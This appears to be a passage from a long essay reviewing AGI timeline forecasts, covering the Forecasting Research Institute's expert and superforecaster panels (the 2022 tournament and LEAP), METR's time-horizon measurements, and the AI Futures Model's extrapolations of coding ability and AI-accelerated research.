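As of late 2026, the 60 percent estimate for algorithms looks too low. The AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem removes one of the better reasons for thinking the necessary algorithms were decades away, though mathematics is only part of human work.

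The running-cost condition also looks more achievable. If operations per dollar grow by 32 percent a year, as Cotra expected, hardware provides a 260-fold gain over the paper's twenty years. Better software would have to provide the remaining 390-fold gain, or about 35 percent a year. The recent threefold yearly gain from algorithms applies to training, and running costs may have fallen more slowly, especially as newer models do more computation before they answer. Still, 35 percent a year is modest by comparison, and a 50 percent chance of meeting the cost condition is easier to defend than 16 percent.

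The evidence on chips is weaker. The growth in spending on the largest training runs suggests that companies have obtained many more chips for a single project, but they could have done this partly by taking chips from other uses. Running AGI across most of the economy would also take far more chips than training it.

Progress in coding and mathematics does little to show whether the robot condition will be met. In 2023, Sanders proposed a test for fast learning. He would become much more optimistic about AGI if, by 2030, self-driving cars could adapt quickly to unfamiliar signs and rules and so spread rapidly across countries. His view would not change if self-driving taxis worked across the United States but remained rare elsewhere.

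None of the five derailments had stopped progress by late 2026. If the risk were spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance of avoiding all five for the rest of the period would be about 45 percent, up from 38. But the risk of regulation may have grown. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to increase as AI improved, and many AI researchers now favour a slowdown.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 95 percent to the algorithms, 60 percent each to fast learning, robots and chips, 50 percent to running cost, and 45 percent to avoiding derailment. The product is 4.6 percent, more than ten times the published figure. Raising fast learning, robots and chips to 80 percent each gives 11 percent. These are also the three conditions that capable AI researchers and engineers, human or artificial, could do most to bring about. If the algorithms are nearly ready, even 80 percent may be too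 low for each of these conditions.

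## Panels of experts and superforecasters

Sanders conceded several points to critics of the ten probabilities, but only after he and Allyn-Feuer had published their forecast. Forecasting panels collect participants' reasons along with their numbers, and some let participants argue before the forecast is final. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run two panels that asked about AGI: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025.

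### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's 89 experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. Most of its 80 superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of an earlier tournament, which was funded by American intelligence and consisted mainly of geopolitical questions with short deadlines. As Hadshar notes, there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects or to dates decades away.

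Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts as they went, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations of forecasts.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other capable forecasters will say. This encourages people to give their honest forecast if they expect other careful people to reach the same answer, but it also rewards them for correctly predicting a mistake that others share.

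The AGI question was whether Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2014 survey that used loose HLMI, would affirm that AGI existed. He would turn 127 in 2100, so the last column, for 2100, presumably reflects views about AGI more than about him. These are the median answers.

| | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
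| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The superforecasters gave AGI by 2050 less than half the probability that the experts did, but the expert figures are unreliable because so few experts answered. In a separate question, both groups estimated when an "advanced AI" would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

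Discussion during the tournament narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' answers about Bostrom by 42 percent, while the spread among the AI experts tripled. There were only five AI experts, so one person's change of mind could have caused the increase.

A follow-up survey, without discussion or rewards for accuracy, ran from November 2022 to February 2023 and asked directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 13 percent, although those who had also answered the Bostrom question had given 21 percent for 2050. Part of the difference could come from the stricter definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. But the definition can't explain why the median expert gave a 16 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, and only a 10 percent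 chance that it would do so by 2100. The second period includes the first, so some experts must have contradicted themselves.

The teams' reasons for expecting AGI sooner included recent progress, the chance that scaling would keep working, and the possibility that war would start an arms race in AI. Those who expected it later thought that scaling might fail, that the last part of the problem might be the hardest, that governments might slow AI down on purpose, or that war might interrupt research. Some added that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record.

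### The same people every month

LEAP looks more like an ordinary survey, since its members answer separately rather than in teams. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. LEAP calls its surveys waves, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

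LEAP's experts are more prominent than the AI Impacts respondents and come from more fields, but they make up a smaller share of the people the organisers looked for. Murphy and colleagues' lists contained about 4,000 names, of whom 280, or 7 percent, took part, compared with 15 percent in the AI Impacts survey. (Most of the remaining experts presumably joined through recommendations from people already invited.)

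About 28 percent of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences between the members of a group who joined and those who didn't. For example, the company employees who had time for a monthly survey may have expected slower progress than their colleagues.

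The institute plans to repeat some questions every year to see whether individuals have changed their minds. By contrast, a change between two AI Impacts surveys might come partly from a change in who responded. LEAP's first repeated question appeared in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

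Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, halving the gap between the groups. Across all participants, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level.

Experts earn about $167 per survey whatever they answer, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. For yes-or-no events it uses the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A panellist who believes an event has a 30 percent chance expects these scores:

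- Answering 30 percent: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- Answering 10 percent: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

Exaggerating in the other direction, to 50 percent, also gives 0.25, so panellists do best by reporting what they believe. Questions about quantities ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The penalty for a 25th percentile that turns out too high is three times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount, so panellists worsen their expected score if they shift the range up or down from what they believe.

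AI Impacts pays respondents a fixed amount, so they have no financial reason to think hard. But LEAP's incentives are weakest for the forecasts that matter most here, because nobody can soon collect a prize for being right about 2050. The institute won't score the question about AI's impact in 2040, because it considers the answer too subjective.

Each question also has a box for respondents' reasons. Experts wrote an average of 92 words per answer in the first three waves. The institute awards prizes for the best entries, using both human and AI judges. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and superforecasters spent a median of 90.

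Experts have not come to agree by thinking more about the question. Murphy and colleagues used the law of total variance to separate the sources of spread in forecasts on questions that asked for a range. Each person's own uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the spread, and differences between people accounted for 51 percent. An expert who reports only their own uncertainty therefore leaves out about half of the panel's total uncertainty.

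### AGI by 2050, if it comes at all

Wave 8 asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year if they do. To count, an AI system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
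- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition of AGI is harder to meet than loose HLMI, which requires only a typical worker's performance in most professions, and easier than TED-AI, which must match the top experts. Its cost limit is high enough that an AI that did a lawyer's work for four times the lawyer's pay could count as AGI but would not count as strict HLMI.

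The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

A heading in the institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI, but that date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from 50 percent to 40 percent (0.8 × 50).

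| Year | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent. This happens around 2057 if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives about 40 percent by 2047.

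These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 50, 80 and 95 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and, if it does, a 20, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall probabilities for 2050 are then 10, 40 and 86 percent, and the median is 40 percent, the same as 0.8 × 0.5. But if their conditional probabilities for 2050 were 50, 90 and 20 percent, the overall probabilities would be 25, 72 and 19 percent, and the median would be 25 percent. People who think AGI is likely this century probably also expect it sooner, as in the first case, so 40 percent should be close.

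In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecaster estimate doubled in less than four years, which fits the upward shift on LEAP's repeated question, although the definitions and many of the people differ. The expert estimate fell from 45.5 percent to about 40 percent, but no more than 15 experts answered in 2022, so this is little evidence that experts in general became more cautious.

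### What will be true and what a panel will say

The Wave 8 question was when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which the institute can check. That date may be later than the date of feasibility. A laboratory might be able to build AGI two years before anyone sells it, and half the panel might take another three years to be convinced. Someone who expects AGI to become feasible in 2045 could then reasonably answer 2050. If panellists are too easily impressed, the date would instead be too early, because they would agree before the system meets the definition.

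In an earlier question of this kind, in Wave 1, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and forecast what percentage of the panel would at that point choose each as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI can compete with or surpass the best human minds and compresses years of research into days, weeks or months. The average expert's answer was 23 percent for "rapid" and 28 percent for "slow". Murphy and colleagues initially reported these figures as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress, although panellists had been forecasting shares of the panel.

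The percentage of panellists expected to choose a scenario isn't the probability of that scenario. Suppose a panellist, Priya, gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share for "rapid" is therefore 35 percent, although she thinks its probability is 25 percent.

| Question | Priya's answer |
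| --- | --- |
| How likely is rapid progress? | 25% |
| How likely are most panellists to choose "rapid"? | 25% |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid"? | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35% |

LEAP scores single estimates by squared error, so her best answer is the average share, 35 percent. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20 percent.

The first two answers can differ as well. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal imagined someone who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance but thinks the panel may judge wrongly. If the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20 percent chance when it isn't, the probability that it chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent.

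The published 23 percent is hard to interpret. A respondent who misread the question and gave a probability may have meant that rapid progress was 23 percent likely. But someone who read it correctly and shared Priya's expectations about the panel would also answer 23 percent if they thought rapid progress only 5 percent likely (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23). At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question, and titotal reasonably suspects that others did too.

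The institute corrected the wording in the report. It defended the question itself, saying that it needs forecasts it can score and that a panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than one member's. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but may still be able to predict what everyone else will say. Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this.

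The essay recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking separately what the panel will choose. This seems better than using one question for both purposes. LEAP already includes some questions it doesn't score, so it could add the direct question and still ask what the panel will choose.

### Is the slow scenario slow?

In a comment on titotal's essay, Yarrow Bouchard, who had first noticed the error, separately objected that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users tend to expect fast progress in AI, gave mid-2032 as its median date for a reliable household robot. People who expected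 less progress than this scenario describes had no lower option, and calling it "slow" may have led others to treat that much progress as the minimum.

The institute agreed to say that each scenario was only the best match of the three, since "slow" also covered futures with less progress. One of the report's authors defended using only three scenarios as a way to keep the survey short. He added that some people had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

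The objection now looks weaker for mathematics, because AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem, while in the slow scenario AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in 2030. The objection may still be right about household robots. It also shows a weakness of bundled scenarios, since two panellists can choose the same one while disagreeing about nearly everything in it.

Later waves mostly use the scenarios as conditions, so panellists can say what would follow from rapid progress without estimating how likely it is. In May and June 2026, they estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The next wave, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, included economic growth. If progress is rapid through 2030, the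 median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10 percent or more. So even if AI surpasses the best human workers by 2030, the typical panellist expects growth to accelerate by far less than the tenfold that many forecasters use to define TAI.

### Obstacles, and AI that speeds up AI research

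Wave 8 also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's June summary leaves out the answers, but panellists had already described in 2025 what they thought AI systems lacked. In Wave 1 they wrote freely about the systems' cognitive limitations, and the institute grouped the common answers into seven for a question in Wave 2:

- inaccurate or invented information
- shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding
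- no long-term memory
- limited ability to generalise
- limited ability to monitor their own thinking and to keep learning
- limited use of robot bodies
- limited ability to work with other AI systems

Limits in robotics can't block AGI as Wave 8 defines it, because the definition covers only non-physical work. Limits in memory and continued learning seem more serious, since most professionals rely on what they have learned on the job. The barriers to adoption that the panel lists, such as regulation and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations, have less bearing on feasibility.

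AI systems might help to remove these limitations by speeding up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 (November and December 2025) around the claim that this could cause an explosion in capabilities. The highlights published in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* include forecasts of quantities that a speed-up might affect, but no estimate of how much faster research would go.

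| Quantity | Starting level | Median expert forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top score on a set of hard programming problems | | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Market value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million (2025) | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of very large data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| Recent entrants' share of hiring at 15 top technology companies | 7% | About the same through 2040 |

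None of these forecasts looks like an explosion. Data-centre capacity would grow by about 17 percent a year and value per employee by about 7 percent. But both are poor measures of the feedback effect, because companies build data centres for many purposes and a stock market bubble could raise companies' value without any change in research. In their written reasons, some panellists thought a bubble explained the high valuations and the construction, while others expected AI agents to increase revenue without more staff.

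The programming forecast is the most relevant, and it was too low, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. People who underestimate how well AI can program will probably also underestimate how much it can help with AI research.

By Wave 8, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. Yet both groups put AGI nearly twenty years later, even assuming that it arrives this century. Some of that gap could come from occupations that are much harder to automate than programming, and some from the time a panel would take to agree that AGI has arrived. But if AI that can reliably do a day's programming would greatly accelerate AI research, twenty years is a long time for the remaining obstacles to last. The typical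 panellist probably expects the acceleration to be modest.

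## A forecast from trends in coding ability and research automation

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how much AI will speed up AI research. The model extrapolates coding ability to the level of an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its software engineers. It then simulates how research speeds up once AI does the coding, and how soon AI also takes over choosing experiments. In the model's first version, the predicted date for an AC depended mainly on METR's measurements of "time horizons".

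### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, lasting from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four files. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. (For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate it.)

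Each AI then attempts every task several times, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^c)

Here t is the task's length, and c controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon, the length at which the formula gives 80%, is h/4^(1/c).

According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio for Opus 4.6 is five, c is 0.86 and the 80% horizon is 2.4 hours. The curve then predicts that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 89% of tasks that take a person an hour and 9% of tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours).

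The 80% horizon is calculated from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. As METR (2026) noted in January, a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the top and bottom of the data independently, so an AI that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The gap between the two horizons is easier to interpret as a delay, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put at about 14 months, or two doublings at the rate at the time.

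The horizons are also based on how long tasks take a person new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. A 12-hour task on this scale might therefore take someone who knows the code between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. An AC has to replace people who know their company's code, so it may need a horizon much longer than the time those people take on their ordinary tasks.

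### From seven months to about four

The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
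| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but the change of tasks made the recent trend steeper. The change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, which matter most for the latest models.

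Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple may not always be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a horizon of about an hour, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration.

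### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Model sets its requirement for an AC in terms of the 80% horizon. Suppose the requirement is one working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from 2.4 hours in February 2026, the horizon has to double log₂(2,000/2.4), or 9.7, times. At four months per doubling this takes 39 months, until spring 2029. Other assumptions give these dates:

| Doubling time | One month | One year | Three years | 125 years |
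| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 7 months | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 |

The starting point matters less than the table's other inputs. Cotra's 95 percent interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, but at four months per doubling it moves the date by only five months in one direction and ten in the other. Nobody knows which column of the table is right, though. The 125-year requirement is close to a figure that one of the model's authors had seriously proposed. The reasoning is that short tests leave out much of what a real job involves, so an AI needs a huge measured horizon before it can replace an engineer.

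### From coding ability to faster research

A simple extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue whatever happens to its causes. The AI Futures Model instead expresses the trend in terms of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). It uses the horizon only to estimate how much effective compute would produce an AC, by extrapolating from the amount that each past increase in the horizon took.

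The share of coding tasks that AI can do then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve passes through an estimate of today's share and reaches 100 percent at the AC level. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, coding speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 95 percent makes it 20 times as fast. The model is a little more flexible than this formula, because people can partly work around tasks that AI can't do.

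Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but each experiment also needs chips. The model therefore combines coding labour with "experiment compute", the computing power set aside for research, to get the number of experiments. It multiplies this by "research taste", which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. The product is research output, R, and it improves the software according to

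dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

where S is software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computation achieves. A higher β means that further improvements get harder faster. (Davidson's prior used the same equation, with φ in place of 1 − β.) Multiplying S by training computation gives effective compute, which determines how much AI can automate next, and the loop starts again.

Most of this loop comes from Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. He divided AI research into many tasks, estimated how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20 percent of them from AI that can do all of them, and let the automated work feed back into progress. The AI Futures Project kept the task-by-task automation, the diminishing returns and the feedback through effective compute. It dropped the automation of chip research, as well as Cotra's brain comparisons, which Davidson had used to set the final requirement,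 and it added research taste. Davidson's own settings gave AGI in 2040, about ten years later than the model gives with the updated inputs described earlier.

### When the loop accelerates

The loop accelerates only if software improves faster than further improvements get harder. Dividing the equation by S gives the growth rate of software, R/S^β. Suppose AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles research output. Then R is proportional to S and the growth rate is proportional to S^(1−β), which rises over time only if β is below 1. Equivalently, doubling the total research ever done produces 1/β doublings of software efficiency, and growth accelerates if 1/β is more than one.

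The need for compute to run experiments makes this condition harder to meet, because better software produces more AI workers but no more chips. Suppose research output R is proportional to labour^α × compute^ζ. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies R by only 2^α, and growth accelerates only if α is greater than β.

| Case | Months for three successive doublings of software efficiency |
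| --- | --- |
| β = 0.5, chips are no constraint | 12, 8.5, 6 |
| β = 0.5, chips are fixed, α = 0.25 | 12, 14, 17 |
| β = 1.5, chips are no constraint | 12, 17, 24 |

The second row is fairly realistic. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa's cut-down alternative, puts α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and β between 0.3 and 1. With those values, extra AI labour is rarely enough to sustain acceleration. But companies also keep buying chips. If experiment compute grows 2.6-fold a year and ζ is 0.65, that growth alone multiplies research output by almost 1.9 a year. The doublings in the second row would then get shorter again for as long as the purchases continue.

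Better research taste can also compensate for a shortage of chips, because better-chosen experiments yield more from the same hardware. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, then with everything else fixed, growth accelerates when m is greater than β. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. In December, the median estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling would take about 20 percent longer than the last. His estimates were uncertain enough that growth still accelerated from taste alone in 38 percent of his simulations.

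An AC might therefore speed up research only a little at first, or a great deal. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model (2025)*, the forum copy of the announcement, Kwa reports a 90 percent interval of 2 to 201 times for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. Lifland's simulations gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, would follow an AC within a year, and 43 percent within three years.

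The group's previous model, published with *AI 2027*, left out diminishing returns to software research and experiment compute. With median inputs, it put a slightly stronger coding milestone in January 2027, while the December model put it in December 2031. Including experiment compute accounted for about one year of this roughly five-year difference, and a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone accounted for about two.

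### The April and August revisions

The authors publish personal forecasts that start from the model and adjust for what it omits, such as a shortage of training data. They moved these forecasts earlier twice in 2026, before the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in November.

| AC forecast | Median before April | Median in April | August, 10% | August, 50% | August, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
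| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | June 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. They had switched to METR's new tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend. Partly for these reasons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple extrapolation above, his shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 17 months, and his lower requirement brings it forward by another 6. The lower requirement is hard to evaluate because he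 had no measurement linking a horizon of either length to an AC.

By August the authors wanted a method that didn't need this link. Lifland and colleagues preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until an AC arrives is then

D × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1))

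where D is the doubling time and the U's are the uplift required for an AC and the uplift today. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. With the requirement held at 20, other inputs give these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5 months |
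| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | Aug 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Nov 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | June 2027 | Sept 2027 |

The dates are closer together than those from time horizons, but the evidence for the inputs is poor. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April reported an average uplift of 4, up from 1.25 in a survey there seven months earlier. That increase implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after adjusting for an unusually strong new model. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one was a median among 30 heavy users and the later one was a geometric mean.

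Later in the year, METR ran a more controlled comparison, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help them make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in 8, a speed-up of 1.8. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. Repeating this with each new model could produce the trend that the uplift method needs, though speeding up one script with a measurable running time is an easy case for AI.

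A reader of the August update asked why any uplift should lead a company to dismiss its programmers. If AI can't work without people, it produces nothing once they leave, however much it had helped them. An AC can also have a low uplift. In the first section's example of a company with good reason to keep its engineers, the AC's uplift is only 30/8, or 3.75. So the uplift threshold of 20 isn't much firmer than a one-year horizon.

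The third method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It extrapolated this relation to the revenue it expected a company to have when it first builds an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

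All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, but the authors acknowledge they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. The methods also use the same projections of computing power and research labour, so their agreement is little evidence that those projections are right.

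### Is growth faster than exponential?

The most disputed assumption in the December model is that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Kokotajlo defends it by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential trend can never reach.

A small change in this assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches one year in early 2028 instead of spring 2029, and 125 years in late 2028 instead of 2031. By mid-2029 the horizon is infinite. According to METR, changing this input in the full model can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found in December that assuming plain exponential growth would delay his date by five years, to 2034, although a four-month doubling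 time brought it back to 2030.

One commenter on the forum copy objected that an infinite horizon may only be a fact about the scale. Suppose an AC needs 16 times today's effective compute. If horizons grow faster than expected, AI might reach a one-year horizon with only 4 times, but an AC would still need 16. One of the authors replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence of an AC. This reply is good if the horizon is practically unlimited, but much weaker if it is one year, because nobody knows whether a one-year horizon is enough for an AC.

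The data so far can be explained without a growth rate that keeps rising. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* justifies using an exponential on the grounds that it fitted results up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports a broader test, which fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

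Three of the measures had accelerated, and WeirdML had not. A pair of straight lines best described the three, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which do more computation before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On METR's measure, this means that growth switched from one exponential to a faster one rather than speeding up continuously. But several continuously accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't rule them out.

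The switch also has a plausible cause that may not last. Starting from a very low level in 2024, companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Kokotajlo expected the expansion to slow once reinforcement learning made up most of the cost of training, and in December he thought a slowdown within two years was more likely than not.

Kwa's simpler model avoids the dispute by leaving out time horizons. It has 8 inputs instead of 33, rules out faster-than-exponential growth of this kind, and assumes that AI never automates every task. Its median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is still 2032, which suggests that the general forecast doesn't depend on the disputed assumption, even if the earliest dates do. But Kwa took many of his inputs from other forecasting models, and he assumed that software efficiency was growing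 fivefold a year, compared with the threefold gain that Epoch measured for algorithms.

### Measuring research judgement

The authors said in December that only some of the model's inputs rest on data, and that they trusted its forecasts less for the period after the AC than for the period before it. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027 because timing people on ever longer tasks is expensive. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

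METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some test judgement, which is closer to research taste than to coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

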